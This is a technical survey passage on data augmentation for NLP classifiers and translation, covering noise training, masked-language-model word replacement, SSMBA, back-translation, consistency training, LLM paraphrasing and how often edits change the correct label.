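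Training on noisy text reduces the harm from character errors. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models to judge how similar sentences are, and one model's training data included sentences paired with misspelled copies. With 10% of characters wrong, the ordinary model kept 52% of its score on clean text and the noise-trained model kept 59%. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a large language model, to classify film reviews. Adding noisy examples improved accuracy by 5%, 6% and 19% at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, without reducing accuracy on clean text. The largest gain came at a noise rate that ordinary writing rarely reaches, and a program generated the errors in both training and testing.

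### Real misspellings

Several of the best tests with real errors use machine translation instead of classification. They score translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested translation models on sentences with inserted errors, which were collected from Wikipedia articles and language learners' essays. Training on scrambled words and keyboard slips barely helped with these errors. Training on the collected errors brought the German score almost back to its level on clean text, but the test errors came from the same list as the training errors.

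Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got much better results with a different mixture. They left 60% of words unchanged and gave each word a 10% chance of each of four errors: a deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letter. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, used corrected essays and web discussions to estimate how often people make each kind of error, then generated training errors at those rates. They tested on 2,223 unedited sentences from users of a translation website.

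| Study | Test text | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | German, collected errors | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | German, collected errors in 39% of tokens | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | German, collected errors in 10% of tokens | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | German, collected errors in 2% of tokens | 32.7 | 33.0 |
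| Karpukhin and colleagues | French Reddit posts | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | English Reddit posts | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Náplava and colleagues | Czech sentences from users | 43.3 | 47.0 |

The choice of errors probably explains much of the difference between the first two studies. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial errors never changed the length of a word, but of the roughly 40 real German errors they examined, 32% were missing letters and 34% were phonetic misspellings. Deletion was also the most useful part of Karpukhin's mixture. Removing it lowered the score on the heaviest noise from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points. Karpukhin's translation model built each word's representation from its letters, so the ranking of errors may differ for models that use tokens.

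Náplava's experiment is the closest to actual use. The ordinary model scored 50.9 on hand-corrected versions of the same sentences, so the users' errors lowered its score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered about half of that loss but lowered the score on the corrected text by 0.4 points. Running a grammar corrector on the input recovered only 0.8 points. For grammatical analysis and finding names, which had much less labelled training data, correcting the input worked better than noise training. The same could be true of small text classifiers.

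The benefit also depends on who is writing. In the collections Náplava and colleagues used, about 5% of tokens needed correction in essays by native English-speaking students, 16% in Czech web discussions and 22% in essays by learners of Czech. Karpukhin's German results suggest a small gain at the lowest of these rates and a useful one at the other two, although the two studies count errors differently.

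More recent models still have trouble with typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models using *MulTypo*, a program that imitates slips on the keyboard layouts of different languages. The typos lowered the performance of both small and large models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved results on clean text but may have made the models more vulnerable to typos. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) found that a single typo could change the decision of a classifier that chooses among options described in words, even when the model had given that decision a probability of 0.9999. In exploratory runs, training with noise raised accuracy on noisy text without lowering it on clean text.

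### Informal writing and dialects

Noise training made little difference on Reddit posts, where misspellings are only a small part of what makes the text unusual. Karpukhin and colleagues also point to new words, foreign terms, emoticons and unusual grammar. Even spelling variants can differ greatly from the standard form, as when French speakers shorten "catholique" to "catho". Deleting one random letter does not prepare a model for such variation, so imitating typos helps much more with careless spelling than with a change of register.

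Dialects are a more favourable case when they differ from the standard language mainly in spelling. *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2023) describes earlier work by Aepli and Sennrich on labelling parts of speech, in which noise in 15% of words consistently helped when the training and test languages were closely related. Srivastava and Chiang used much more noise for classification. They fine-tuned BERT models on one clean copy of the data and four noisy copies, each with its own kind of letter error. These are the accuracies when every word in the noisy copies had an error:

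| Task | Training language | Test language | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent | German | German | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| | | Swiss German | 74.9% | 95.3% |
| | | South Tyrolean German | 59.5% | 90.5% |
| | | English | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| News topic | Romanian | Moldavian | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Spanish (Spain) | Latin American Spanish, average of four countries | 60.8% | 59.4% |

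Noise removed about four fifths of the errors on Swiss German without any Swiss German training text. The task suits the method, because one word such as "sunnig" can show that a user is asking about the weather. The topic and sentiment tasks depend less on single cue words, and noise did not help with either. The Spanish training set was also small, with 1,126 tweets. Noise cannot teach a model that Swiss German speakers may write "Wecker" where the German training sentences have "Alarm".

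Noise also raised the German model's accuracy on Italian from 21.3% to 44.4%. Italian is not a respelling of German, so some of the benefit probably came from regularisation here too.

### Replacing words with a language model

A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it can suggest replacements that fit a particular sentence. If S is the sentence and tᵢ the hidden word, the model gives a probability to every possible replacement:

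p(· | S without tᵢ)

The fit may be to the grammar and not to the label. In the favourable review, "pathetic" fits where "superior" was, but the new sentence no longer reads as praise. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, therefore supply the label y as well:

p(· | y, S without tᵢ)

CBERT starts from BERT and replaces the input that normally marks the first or second sentence with one that marks the label. The method fine-tunes this model to fill gaps in the labelled training sentences, then hides one or two words in each sentence, has it fill them in, and adds the completed versions to the training set.

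Across six classification tasks, a recurrent network's average accuracy was 77.4% without augmentation, 77.4% with dictionary synonyms, 78.6% with ordinary BERT and 79.4% with CBERT. The corresponding figures for a convolutional network were 77.5%, 77.5%, 79.0% and 79.6%. Most of the gain came from using BERT, and CBERT's use of the label added less than a percentage point. Wu and colleagues took the no-augmentation and synonym figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain.

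### SSMBA: corrupt, rebuild, relabel

SSMBA can correct the label afterwards instead of giving it to the language model. Ng and colleagues picture plausible sentences as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all strings of words. SSMBA corrupts a sentence, which moves it off the surface, and then uses a language model to move it back to a nearby point. In terms of vicinal risk, the cloud around each example consists of plausible sentences.

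The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a classifier f on the original data.
2. Choose a share of the tokens in a sentence x at random, often 40% for reviews. Hide 80% of the chosen tokens, exchange 10% for random ones and leave 10% as they are. The result is x′.
3. Let a pretrained masked language model predict the chosen tokens, and draw each one at random according to its predicted probability. This gives the new sentence x̂.
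4. Keep the original label y, or relabel x̂ with f. A hard label is the category f considers most likely, and a soft label is its full set of probabilities, such as 80% favourable and 20% unfavourable.
5. Make five new sentences from each original and train a new classifier on everything.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, rebuilds the corrupted text and needs no fine-tuning on the task. Ng and colleagues chose the share of corrupted tokens and the labelling method by accuracy on in-distribution data, so the out-of-distribution tests did not influence either choice.

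### Results on other domains

The sentiment tests cover Amazon reviews of different products, Yelp reviews of restaurants with different cuisines, and the short and long film reviews. Ng and colleagues trained a model on one domain at a time and tested it on that domain and the others. They did the same with two collections for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI contains ten genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations. ANLI has three rounds of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. Each cell gives average accuracy in-distribution, then out-of-distribution:

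| Augmentation | Sentiment, recurrent | Sentiment, convolutional | MNLI, RoBERTa | ANLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% / 66.2% | 71.7% / 67.6% | 84.3% / 80.6% | 42.5% / 43.8% |
| EDA | 67.6% / 63.6% | 69.1% / 65.7% | 83.4% / 80.3% | 45.6% / 42.8% |
| CBERT | 70.2% / 66.6% | 71.7% / 67.5% | 84.2% / 80.3% | 46.7% / 43.5% |
| Back-translation | 70.6% / 66.5% | 71.8% / 67.9% | 84.2% / 81.0% | 45.9% / 42.9% |
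| SSMBA | 71.0% / 67.3% | 72.1% / 68.3% | 85.7% / 82.4% | 48.5% / 43.8% |

EDA generally lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. This fits Karimi's finding that EDA harms models with plenty of data, since most of the sentiment training sets had 25,000 reviews. The one clear exception was on film reviews of the unfamiliar length, where EDA raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 72.1% to 74.2%, close to SSMBA's 74.7%.

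SSMBA had the best out-of-distribution average for sentiment and MNLI, but it also raised in-distribution accuracy, so little of the gain may be effective robustness. Ng and colleagues did not fit a trend line, but if we assume one that has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through the unaugmented model, the in-distribution gain on MNLI predicts 82.3% on other genres, almost exactly what SSMBA achieved. For the recurrent network, the same calculation gives 67.0%, and the actual figure was 67.3%.

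On ANLI, SSMBA raised in-distribution accuracy by 6 points but did not change out-of-distribution accuracy. ANLI is a poor test of natural shift because its examples were designed to cause errors.

### Borrowed pretraining

The sentiment classifiers were trained from scratch, starting with random word embeddings. RoBERTa is pretrained, so a classifier trained on its replacements can learn which words occur in similar contexts, including words that are rare in the reviews. SSMBA's gain on sentiment may therefore come from RoBERTa's pretraining, and a developer could get that benefit more directly by fine-tuning RoBERTa as the classifier.

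Some of the results fit this explanation. EDA, which relies on a dictionary, hurt performance where SSMBA improved it. In a test on reviews of baby clothing, SSMBA improved a convolutional network even when it corrupted 95% of the tokens. Almost nothing of the original review remains at that level, so the benefit must have come largely from RoBERTa's text and the relabelling. But CBERT also uses a pretrained model, and it slightly lowered the convolutional network's average, so using a pretrained model does not guarantee a gain.

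The MNLI result is the best evidence that SSMBA does more than pass on what the rebuilding model learned in pretraining. In that experiment, the classifier and the rebuilding model both started from the same version of RoBERTa, yet accuracy on other genres rose by 1.8 points. However, fine-tuning can erase some of what a model learned in pretraining, and training on sentences generated by the original RoBERTa might restore it.

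The MNLI experiment also used soft labels, which can regularise a model even when the sentences stay the same. Ng and colleagues report no run with soft labels on the original sentences, so it is unknown how much of the 1.8 points came from rewriting. Relabelling cannot explain the recurrent networks' gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews, because the new sentences kept the original labels, but those networks had no pretraining of their own.

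## Back-translation and paraphrasing

SSMBA keeps part of each sentence and reconstructs the rest. Back-translation can change a whole sentence, including its word order, by translating it into a second language and back. It also uses what other models have learned, in this case translation systems trained on millions of sentence pairs.

### From translation to paraphrase

Back-translation began in machine translation. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) dates the first experiments to 2009. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) applied it to neural networks in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To train an English-to-German system on German news that had no English version, they translated the news into English with a German-to-English system and added the resulting pairs to the training data. The English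 side contained machine errors, but people had written the German side, which the system learns to produce.

Adding back-translated news to the training data raised the BLEU score on news from 22.8 to 25.7. It also helped when the domain and register shifted to transcripts of TED talks, where it raised the score of a system trained on translated news from 24.0 to 25.5. Fine-tuning on back-translated talks raised the score to 26.7, compared with 28.4 for fine-tuning on human-translated talks.

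Some of the benefit of back-translation comes from regularisation. When Sennrich and colleagues back-translated English sentences already in the training data for Turkish-to-English translation, the BLEU score rose by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 when they used new English text.

In text classification, back-translation means translating a labelled sentence into another language, called the pivot, and then back. The resulting paraphrase keeps the original label. Unlike Sennrich's method, this adds no new human writing to the training set, because any new wording comes from the translation systems.

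### One sentence through German

Suppose a film review contains the sentence "The plot drags, but the cast is wonderful." In German this could be "Die Handlung zieht sich, aber die Besetzung ist wunderbar." Both German nouns are ambiguous: "Handlung" can also mean "action", and "Besetzung" can mean a military occupation. Here are three invented translations back into English, with the number of words that differ from the original:

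| Translation back into English | Words replaced, added or removed |
|---|---|
| The plot drags on, but the cast is wonderful. | 1 |
| The story is slow, but the actors are wonderful. | 5 |
| The action is dragging on, but the occupation is marvellous. | 6 |

Beam search, the usual way to produce a translation, extends several partial sentences at once and returns the most probable one it finds. It would probably return something like the first row, which adds little variety. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so it could produce any of the three. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives word i a score zᵢ, then

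p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A word four times as likely as another at a sampling temperature of 1 is 5.7 times as likely at 0.8 and 16 times as likely at 0.5. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, found that a temperature of 0 gave valid but identical paraphrases and a temperature of 1 gave varied but barely readable ones. Temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best for training classifiers.

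*How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020) describes a rule that favours variety more directly: translate each sentence into German once, translate that back into six English candidates, and keep the one with the most word changes. The researchers got their best results with this rule, but they warn that it needs adjusting to the translation system. In the example above, it would select the mistranslation. That sentence still praises something, so it might do little harm to a classifier that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but it would mislead one that looks for comments on acting.

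Some inaccuracy in back-translations can be worth accepting. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) trained English-to-German systems on 24 million back-translated sentences and varied how they generated the English side. They measured how predictable this English was by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. Human-written English had a perplexity of 75.

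| English side of the added data | Perplexity | Average BLEU after training |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 31.0 |
| Beam search | 72 | 31.8 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 87 | 32.9 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 500 | 33.5 |
| Beam search, then random word edits | 2,824 | 33.4 |

Beam search produced text slightly more predictable than human writing and helped least. Sampling helped more, even though it sometimes added content that was not in the German source, such as "Mr President" at the start of one sentence. Sampling lost this advantage when the original training set was small, which is when developers of classifiers most often want augmentation. A translation system also learns to produce the human-written side of each pair, whereas a classifier has only the altered text and a label that may no longer fit.

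The variety and accuracy of back-translation also depend on the translation system. Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020) found in *Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Transformer Models* that back-translation produced the most varied vocabulary of the methods they compared and preserved labels best on two datasets. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Emotion Classification in Low-Resource Settings* (2024) also found that back-translation produced the most varied wording. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), most back-translations were less varied than paraphrases by GPT models but closer in meaning to the original.

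### Consistency training on unlabelled text

A paraphrase can be useful even when nobody knows the correct label. In Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), Xie and colleagues train a classifier to make the same prediction for an unlabelled text and its back-translation, while it also learns from a few labelled examples. The training program minimises

E[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E[H(p̃(· | u), p(· | û))]

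The left-hand average is the ordinary loss on labelled examples x with labels y. The right-hand average is over unlabelled texts u and their paraphrases û. H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction for the paraphrase matches the prediction for the original. The tilde marks a copy of the model that stays fixed during each update, so this term adjusts only the prediction for the paraphrase. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments.

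Xie and colleagues explain the benefit by imagining a link between any two texts that are possible paraphrases of each other. Linked texts form groups, and if paraphrasing never changes a label, one labelled example is enough to label its whole group. With k equally common groups and m labelled examples, the chance that a new text belongs to a group without any label is

(1 − 1/k)^m

Suppose paraphrases link texts into ten equally sized groups, and 20 examples are chosen at random for labelling. A given group then has a 12% chance of containing no labelled example. If more varied paraphrases merge the ten groups into five, that chance falls to 1%. Paraphrasing only the labelled examples would reach just their immediate neighbours, because distant members of a group are connected through unlabelled texts.

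These are some of the error rates, without and with UDA:

| Starting model | Film reviews, 20 labels | Amazon reviews, 20 labels | Yelp star ratings, 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Transformer | 43.3% → 25.2% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 50.8% → 41.4% |
| BERT large | 11.7% → 4.8% | 15.5% → 3.9% | 38.9% → 33.5% |
| BERT large, also pretrained on unlabelled reviews | 6.5% → 4.2% | 12.2% → 3.5% | 32.4% → 32.1% |

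With 20 labelled film reviews, the best UDA model had a lower error rate than BERT large had with 25,000 (4.5%). But the bottom row shows that developers can benefit from unlabelled text without paraphrasing it. Continuing BERT's fill-in-the-gap pretraining on unlabelled reviews cut its error on film reviews from 11.7% to 6.5%. On Yelp, this worked better than UDA, and adding UDA afterwards reduced the error by only 0.3 points, but on Amazon reviews, most of the improvement required UDA.

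The Yelp result for the untrained Transformer also depended on a precaution against over-fitting. The training program ignored a labelled review whenever the model gave its correct rating a probability above a limit, which rose from 20% to 100% during training. Without this precaution, the error was 50.8%, the same as without UDA, even though the model was also trained on six million unlabelled reviews.

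Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, tested which parts of UDA matter, using ten labelled examples per category. When they applied the consistency loss only to the labelled examples, they got between 20% and 48% of the full gain on reviews. They also tried replacing 30% of the words with random ones instead of using back-translation, and this worked as well or better on film, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Xie and colleagues had found back-translation slightly better on Yelp, with an error of 41.4% compared with 43.4% for random replacement. Both errors were far below the 50.8% without UDA, so most of the gain seems to come from consistency training rather than from accurate paraphrases.

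In all these experiments, the unlabelled text came from the same kind of source as the test data. The method could plausibly help with distribution shift if a developer had unlabelled text from the new domain, but much of the benefit would come from having that text.

### Which shifts a round trip covers

Translating a text into another language and back changes its wording and syntax but keeps its subject. Training on paraphrased film reviews therefore won't teach a classifier the vocabulary of kitchen appliances. In the SSMBA experiments, back-translation changed average accuracy on other domains by less than a percentage point in either direction.

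The translation systems can also fail on specialised text. One of Lowell's tasks was to decide from sentences in a clinical trial report whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or done neither. UDA with back-translation lowered F1 by 7.5 points compared with ordinary training, while random word replacement raised it by 6. Lowell and colleagues attribute the loss to translation models that were not trained on scientific writing. This is a problem when back-translation is used to address domain shift, because translation models are less likely to have been trained on text from more unusual domains.

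Back-translation can also replace slang with standard English, so the classifier doesn't get another example of informal writing. One message in the 2024 emotion study reads "Only 6 eggs from ER. Kind of gutted." Here "ER" probably means egg retrieval during fertility treatment, and "gutted" is British slang for very disappointed. An accurate round trip might turn the second sentence into "I am rather disappointed", which keeps the emotion but loses the slang. A poor one might also translate "ER" as "emergency room".

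Translation systems favour common wording, as the low perplexity of beam search output suggests. Raising the sampling temperature makes the wording less predictable, but unlikely words are not necessarily slang or dialect. Back-translating formal text mostly adds more formal text to a classifier's training data. Sennrich's system could adapt from news to talks because it was trained on the words of real speakers.

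Consistency training could make better use of this tendency. If a developer has unlabelled messages in slang and a translator that handles slang well, round-trip translation pairs each message with a more standard version. Training the classifier to make similar predictions for both versions would help it apply what it learned from standard text to slang. The same could work for a dialect, but only if the translator already handles that dialect well.

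### Question answering on new domains

Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, tested back-translation on new domains. They trained XLNet, a large pretrained language model, to find the answer to a question within a passage. They used six collections of questions for training and six others for testing, which included biomedical questions and school textbooks. They paraphrased varying proportions of the questions and passages by translating them into German and back. In some versions, they paraphrased more of the examples that an earlier model had answered badly. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

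Longpre and colleagues report an average F1 on the new collections of 68.1 without back-translation and between 65.6 and 67.5 in the twelve settings with it. The lowest score came from the setting that concentrated most heavily on difficult examples. In three settings, the average on familiar collections rose slightly while the average on new ones fell, so back-translation reduced effective robustness there. However, all twelve comparisons use the same unaugmented model, so an unusually good training run for that model would make every augmented one look worse.

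Longpre and colleagues suggest that XLNet could already handle most of the variation that paraphrases introduce, and that the six training datasets were already diverse. They did see small gains with a smaller BERT model, which fits the first explanation.

Label errors may also have contributed. In question answering, the label is a span of the passage, and back-translation can reword it. When the exact answer no longer appeared, the program searched for the words whose letter pairs best matched those of the original answer, so it could mark the wrong words as correct. This cannot happen when the label applies to a whole review.

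Training on varied real data was more useful. BERT models first trained on all six collections almost always found more exact answers than those trained on only one, on both new and familiar collections.

### Paraphrase by large language models

Developers can now ask a large language model for a paraphrase without translating anything. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, tested whether this is worth the expense. They compared paraphrases written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B with the older methods of back-translation and using BERT to insert or replace words. They fine-tuned three classifiers from the BERT family a total of 267,300 times, on six datasets of news, reviews and user requests, with between 5 and 100 original examples per category.

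These are the approximate costs of making 15 copies of each example, with 100 examples per category:

| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| BERT word insertion | 40 minutes | $0.30 |
| Back-translation | 47 minutes | $3 |
| Language model paraphrase | 70 minutes | $5 |

Among the older methods, word insertion performed best more often than back-translation did. About 80% of the back-translations were duplicates, although nearly all kept the correct label. Language model paraphrases were more varied, and every one in a manually checked sample had the correct label.

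Most comparisons between language model paraphrase and word insertion showed no significant difference in accuracy. Paraphrase helped most with 5 to 20 examples per category, where it raised accuracy by 2% to 11% relative to word insertion under full fine-tuning. With 30 or more, the advantage was 0.5% to 4%, and word insertion was more often the better method. Cegin and colleagues conclude that the extra cost of paraphrasing is justified only for very small sets. The prices and language models date from 2024, so the set size at which paraphrasing is worth its cost may have changed, but its benefit would probably still shrink as the number of real examples grows.

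All those tests were in-distribution. Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Use Random Selection for Now*, added out-of-distribution tests, such as training on tweets and testing on Yelp reviews. They started with 20 examples per category from each of seven datasets and had three newer language models either paraphrase the examples or write new ones. Paraphrasing gave the best in-distribution result in 47 of the 63 combinations of dataset, language model and random starting examples. It gave the best out-of-distribution result in only 21, while writing new examples did better in the other 42.

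Staying close to the original sentences therefore seems to help on familiar text and hurt on unfamiliar text. The results for different prompts suggest the same. Prompts without sample texts never gave the best in-distribution result, but gave the best out-of-distribution result in 10 of the 63 combinations. The researchers suspect that sample texts bias the language model towards the source they came from. However, these counts don't measure how much better the winning method was, and the published comparisons include no classifier trained without augmentation, so they cannot show whether paraphrasing improved out-of-distribution accuracy.

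### Rewriting into a chosen style

Language models can also rewrite text in a requested style, which could correct back-translation's bias towards standard wording. For example, a developer with labelled formal complaints could ask a model to rewrite them as text messages. The idea predates current chatbots. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky cite 2020 work by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, who used style transfer to produce paraphrases in a particular style. They also cite later work that adapted paraphrasing models to specific domains.

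Such rewriting at least targets the right shift, but the text messages a model generates may differ from the ones people send. As with synthetic accents, researchers would need to test on real messages, and compare against rewriting in an unrelated style, to show whether any gain came from imitating the register.

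## When an edit changes the correct label

Word edits and paraphrases usually keep the original label, on the assumption that it still fits the new sentence. Engineers who alter sound or pixels assume the same, with much less risk. Adding noise at 20 dB to one second of speech changes nearly all of its 16,000 samples, by about a tenth of the speech level on average, and the listener still hears the same words. Text is discrete, as *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) points out, so even the smallest edit can alter the part that determines the label. In these invented examples, a single word is enough:

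| Task | Original | Edited | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The ending is not bad. | The ending is bad. | Favourable → unfavourable |
| Inference from "A woman feeds two dogs" | A woman feeds two animals. | A woman feeds three animals. | Follows → contradicts |
| Irony | Great, another delay. | Great, another discount. | Ironic → sincere |
| Toxicity | I would never call you an idiot. | I would call you an idiot. | Acceptable → abusive |
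| Named entities | She flew to Jordan. | She spoke to Jordan. | Place → person |

The same edit can preserve the correct label in one task and change it in another. Replacing one name with another usually preserves a sentiment label, according to *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021), but it can change the correct label when the task is to classify the names. When a task labels each word, inserting a word also shifts every later label. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) therefore has a language model write a new sequence of labels for each altered sentence.

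Edits to speech can also remove sounds needed to determine the correct transcript. Loud noise can cover the final consonant that separates "fifteen" from "fifty", and a time mask can hide the "not" in "do not call back". Context can reveal what is missing from a common phrase, but not from a telephone number.

### Random errors and false rules

If altered copies make up half of a training set and 10% of the copies have the wrong label, then mislabeled copies make up 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% of the set. The harm depends on which examples are mislabeled.

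If the errors are random, every label has the same chance e of being wrong. For a phrase that is truly favourable in a share p of reviews, the share with a favourable label is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 5%, a phrase that is favourable 90% of the time appears favourable 86% of the time. As long as e is below one half, p′ is above one half exactly when p is, so a classifier with enough examples still learns the right answer. With few examples the errors may not cancel, and neural networks tend to memorise mislabelled data, as *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) notes.

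Systematic errors don't cancel out even in a large training set. A training set might contain 1,000 short reviews and one edited copy of each. Among the originals, "worth seeing" appears in 40 favourable reviews and "not worth seeing" in 100 unfavourable ones. If the program deletes "not" from the copies of all 100, 5% of the 2,000 labels are again wrong. But "worth seeing" without "not" now appears 80 times with a favourable label and 100 times with an unfavourable one, so the classifier learns to treat the phrase as a complaint. Random deletion would rarely remove "not" so consistently, but a synonym dictionary can make the same bad substitution every time.

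### How often the label survives

Wei and Zou checked whether EDA preserves labels by feeding altered sentences to a network trained on unaltered ones, rather than by asking people. The network's internal representations of the altered and original sentences were close together. This check can miss the most serious errors, because a network insensitive to "not" would also produce close representations for "good" and "not good".

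Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Can vectors read minds better than experts?*, had trained raters check the labels instead. Their data are answers in which children explain what characters in stories and films think or feel, scored as fail, partial or pass. Two raters scored 165 altered answers for each of seven methods:

| Alteration | Label unchanged | Too incoherent to score |
|---|---|---|
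| Opening phrase, such as "I think" | 96% | 1% |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms chosen by experts for each question | 94% | 2% |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 83% | 10% |
| Similar words, FastText | 77% | 10% |
| Substitutes from PPDB, a paraphrase database | 73% | 12% |
| Similar words, GloVe | 68% | 17% |

FastText and GloVe represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so these methods can treat them as near-synonyms. The raters agreed on only 87% of answers, so some labels probably changed because the cases were hard to judge, not because the edit damaged them.

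The bad labels did surprisingly little harm. GloVe copies made up about a quarter of the training set, so roughly 9% of the examples had a wrong label or made no sense. Adding the copies still raised the F1 of a small BERT model from 92.5 to 94.2, compared with 94.7 for the experts' synonyms. On answers from other places and later years, the scores were 88.9 without augmentation, 89.1 with GloVe and 89.2 with the experts' synonyms. Combining several methods helped more than choosing the most accurate one, but the best combination reached only 89.8 on these answers, against 98.5 on the original collection.

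Cegin and colleagues found fewer errors in news, reviews and user requests. Back-translation preserved the label in 98% to 99% of the texts they checked, and inserting or replacing words did so in 95% to 97%, with most of the errors in names. The researchers checked the texts themselves and could see the original sentence and its label, which may have made them lenient.

Larger audits come from research on adversarial attacks, which replace words until a classifier makes a mistake. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge film and Yelp reviews altered by nine attacks. These are the shares that people gave the original label:

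| How the attack finds replacements | Original label |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.8% |
| Masked language model | 55.4% (BAE), 55.4% (CLARE), 71.1% (BERTAttack) |
| Evolutionary search | 63.5% (PSO), 84.2% (FGA), 87.5% (IGA) |
| Greedy search | 74.8% (PWWS), 85.9% (TextFooler), 86.8% (Kuleshov) |

With two possible labels, 55% is close to guessing. But these rates probably overstate the risk of ordinary augmentation. An attack keeps only edits that change the classifier's answer, and reversing the meaning is an easy way to do that.

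The risk also depends on the task. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of short film reviews but only 85% of inference examples. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), attacks lowered graduate students' accuracy on true-or-false items from 85% to 74%. Edits are less likely to change the correct label of a long review, probably because the review contains other evidence of the writer's opinion. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that people's accuracy on altered IMDb film reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals.

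### Filters, relabelling and model judges

A common precaution is to discard copies that differ too much from the original. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) lists filters based on shared wording, on the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and on scores from a model. Shared wording is a poor guide to the label. If the original is "The ending is good", a strict threshold would keep "The ending is not good" because it contains every word of the original, even though the correct label has changed. The same threshold would discard "I liked how it finished", a paraphrase that shares no words with the original.

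Embeddings can fail in the same way. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, compared film reviews with versions that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The average BERTScore, which measures how similar BERT's representations of two texts are, was 0.969, where 1 means identical. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people, too, may call two sentences "similar" when a few changed words alter the meaning, and recommends asking them whether the meaning is preserved.

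Comparing a new text with real examples of its category may work better. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) kept generated texts whose embeddings were close to those of real examples, and their simplest distance filter consistently beat more complex ones. This kind of filter should catch a sports story labelled as business more easily than a text whose label is wrong because a "not" is missing.

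SSMBA offers relabelling as an option, but the new labels are only as accurate as the model that supplies them. If that model is 80% accurate on the new texts, 20% of the new labels will be wrong, twice the error rate in the earlier example. These errors are also systematic. A model that takes "not bad" for criticism will mislabel every new sentence containing it, and the model trained on those labels will learn the mistake from more examples. Such errors may explain why SSMBA did better with the original labels on Amazon and Yelp reviews. *PromptAug* (2025) avoids relabelling because baseline classifiers were poor at its task of distinguishing types of conflict. It checks only whether the intended label is valid for each text and discards the text if the label is not.

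Another filter keeps only copies whose label the trained model predicts with high confidence. This removes errors, but also many examples the model could learn from. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* describes a method that kept only the most confident cases and improved robustness to attacks but not accuracy. *Filtering with Confidence* concludes that the safest examples are not always the best to keep. The problem could be worse under distribution shift, because a model is often less confident about the unfamiliar wording it needs to learn. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* instead keeps every machine-generated label and weights it by how consistently the models behave during training.

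A large language model can also check the labels. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026), generated examples matched their intended labels more often when language model agents verified them, although a trained model also judged the matches. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared model judges with people on edits meant to reverse a label. The judges that were most accurate on the classification task agreed only weakly with people about whether the label had changed. People did not always agree with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

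The strictest way to check that an edit hasn't changed the correct label is to ask several people. For the test set in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), five annotators labelled each altered example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on the original label. Doing this for a whole training set would use up most of the money that augmentation saves.

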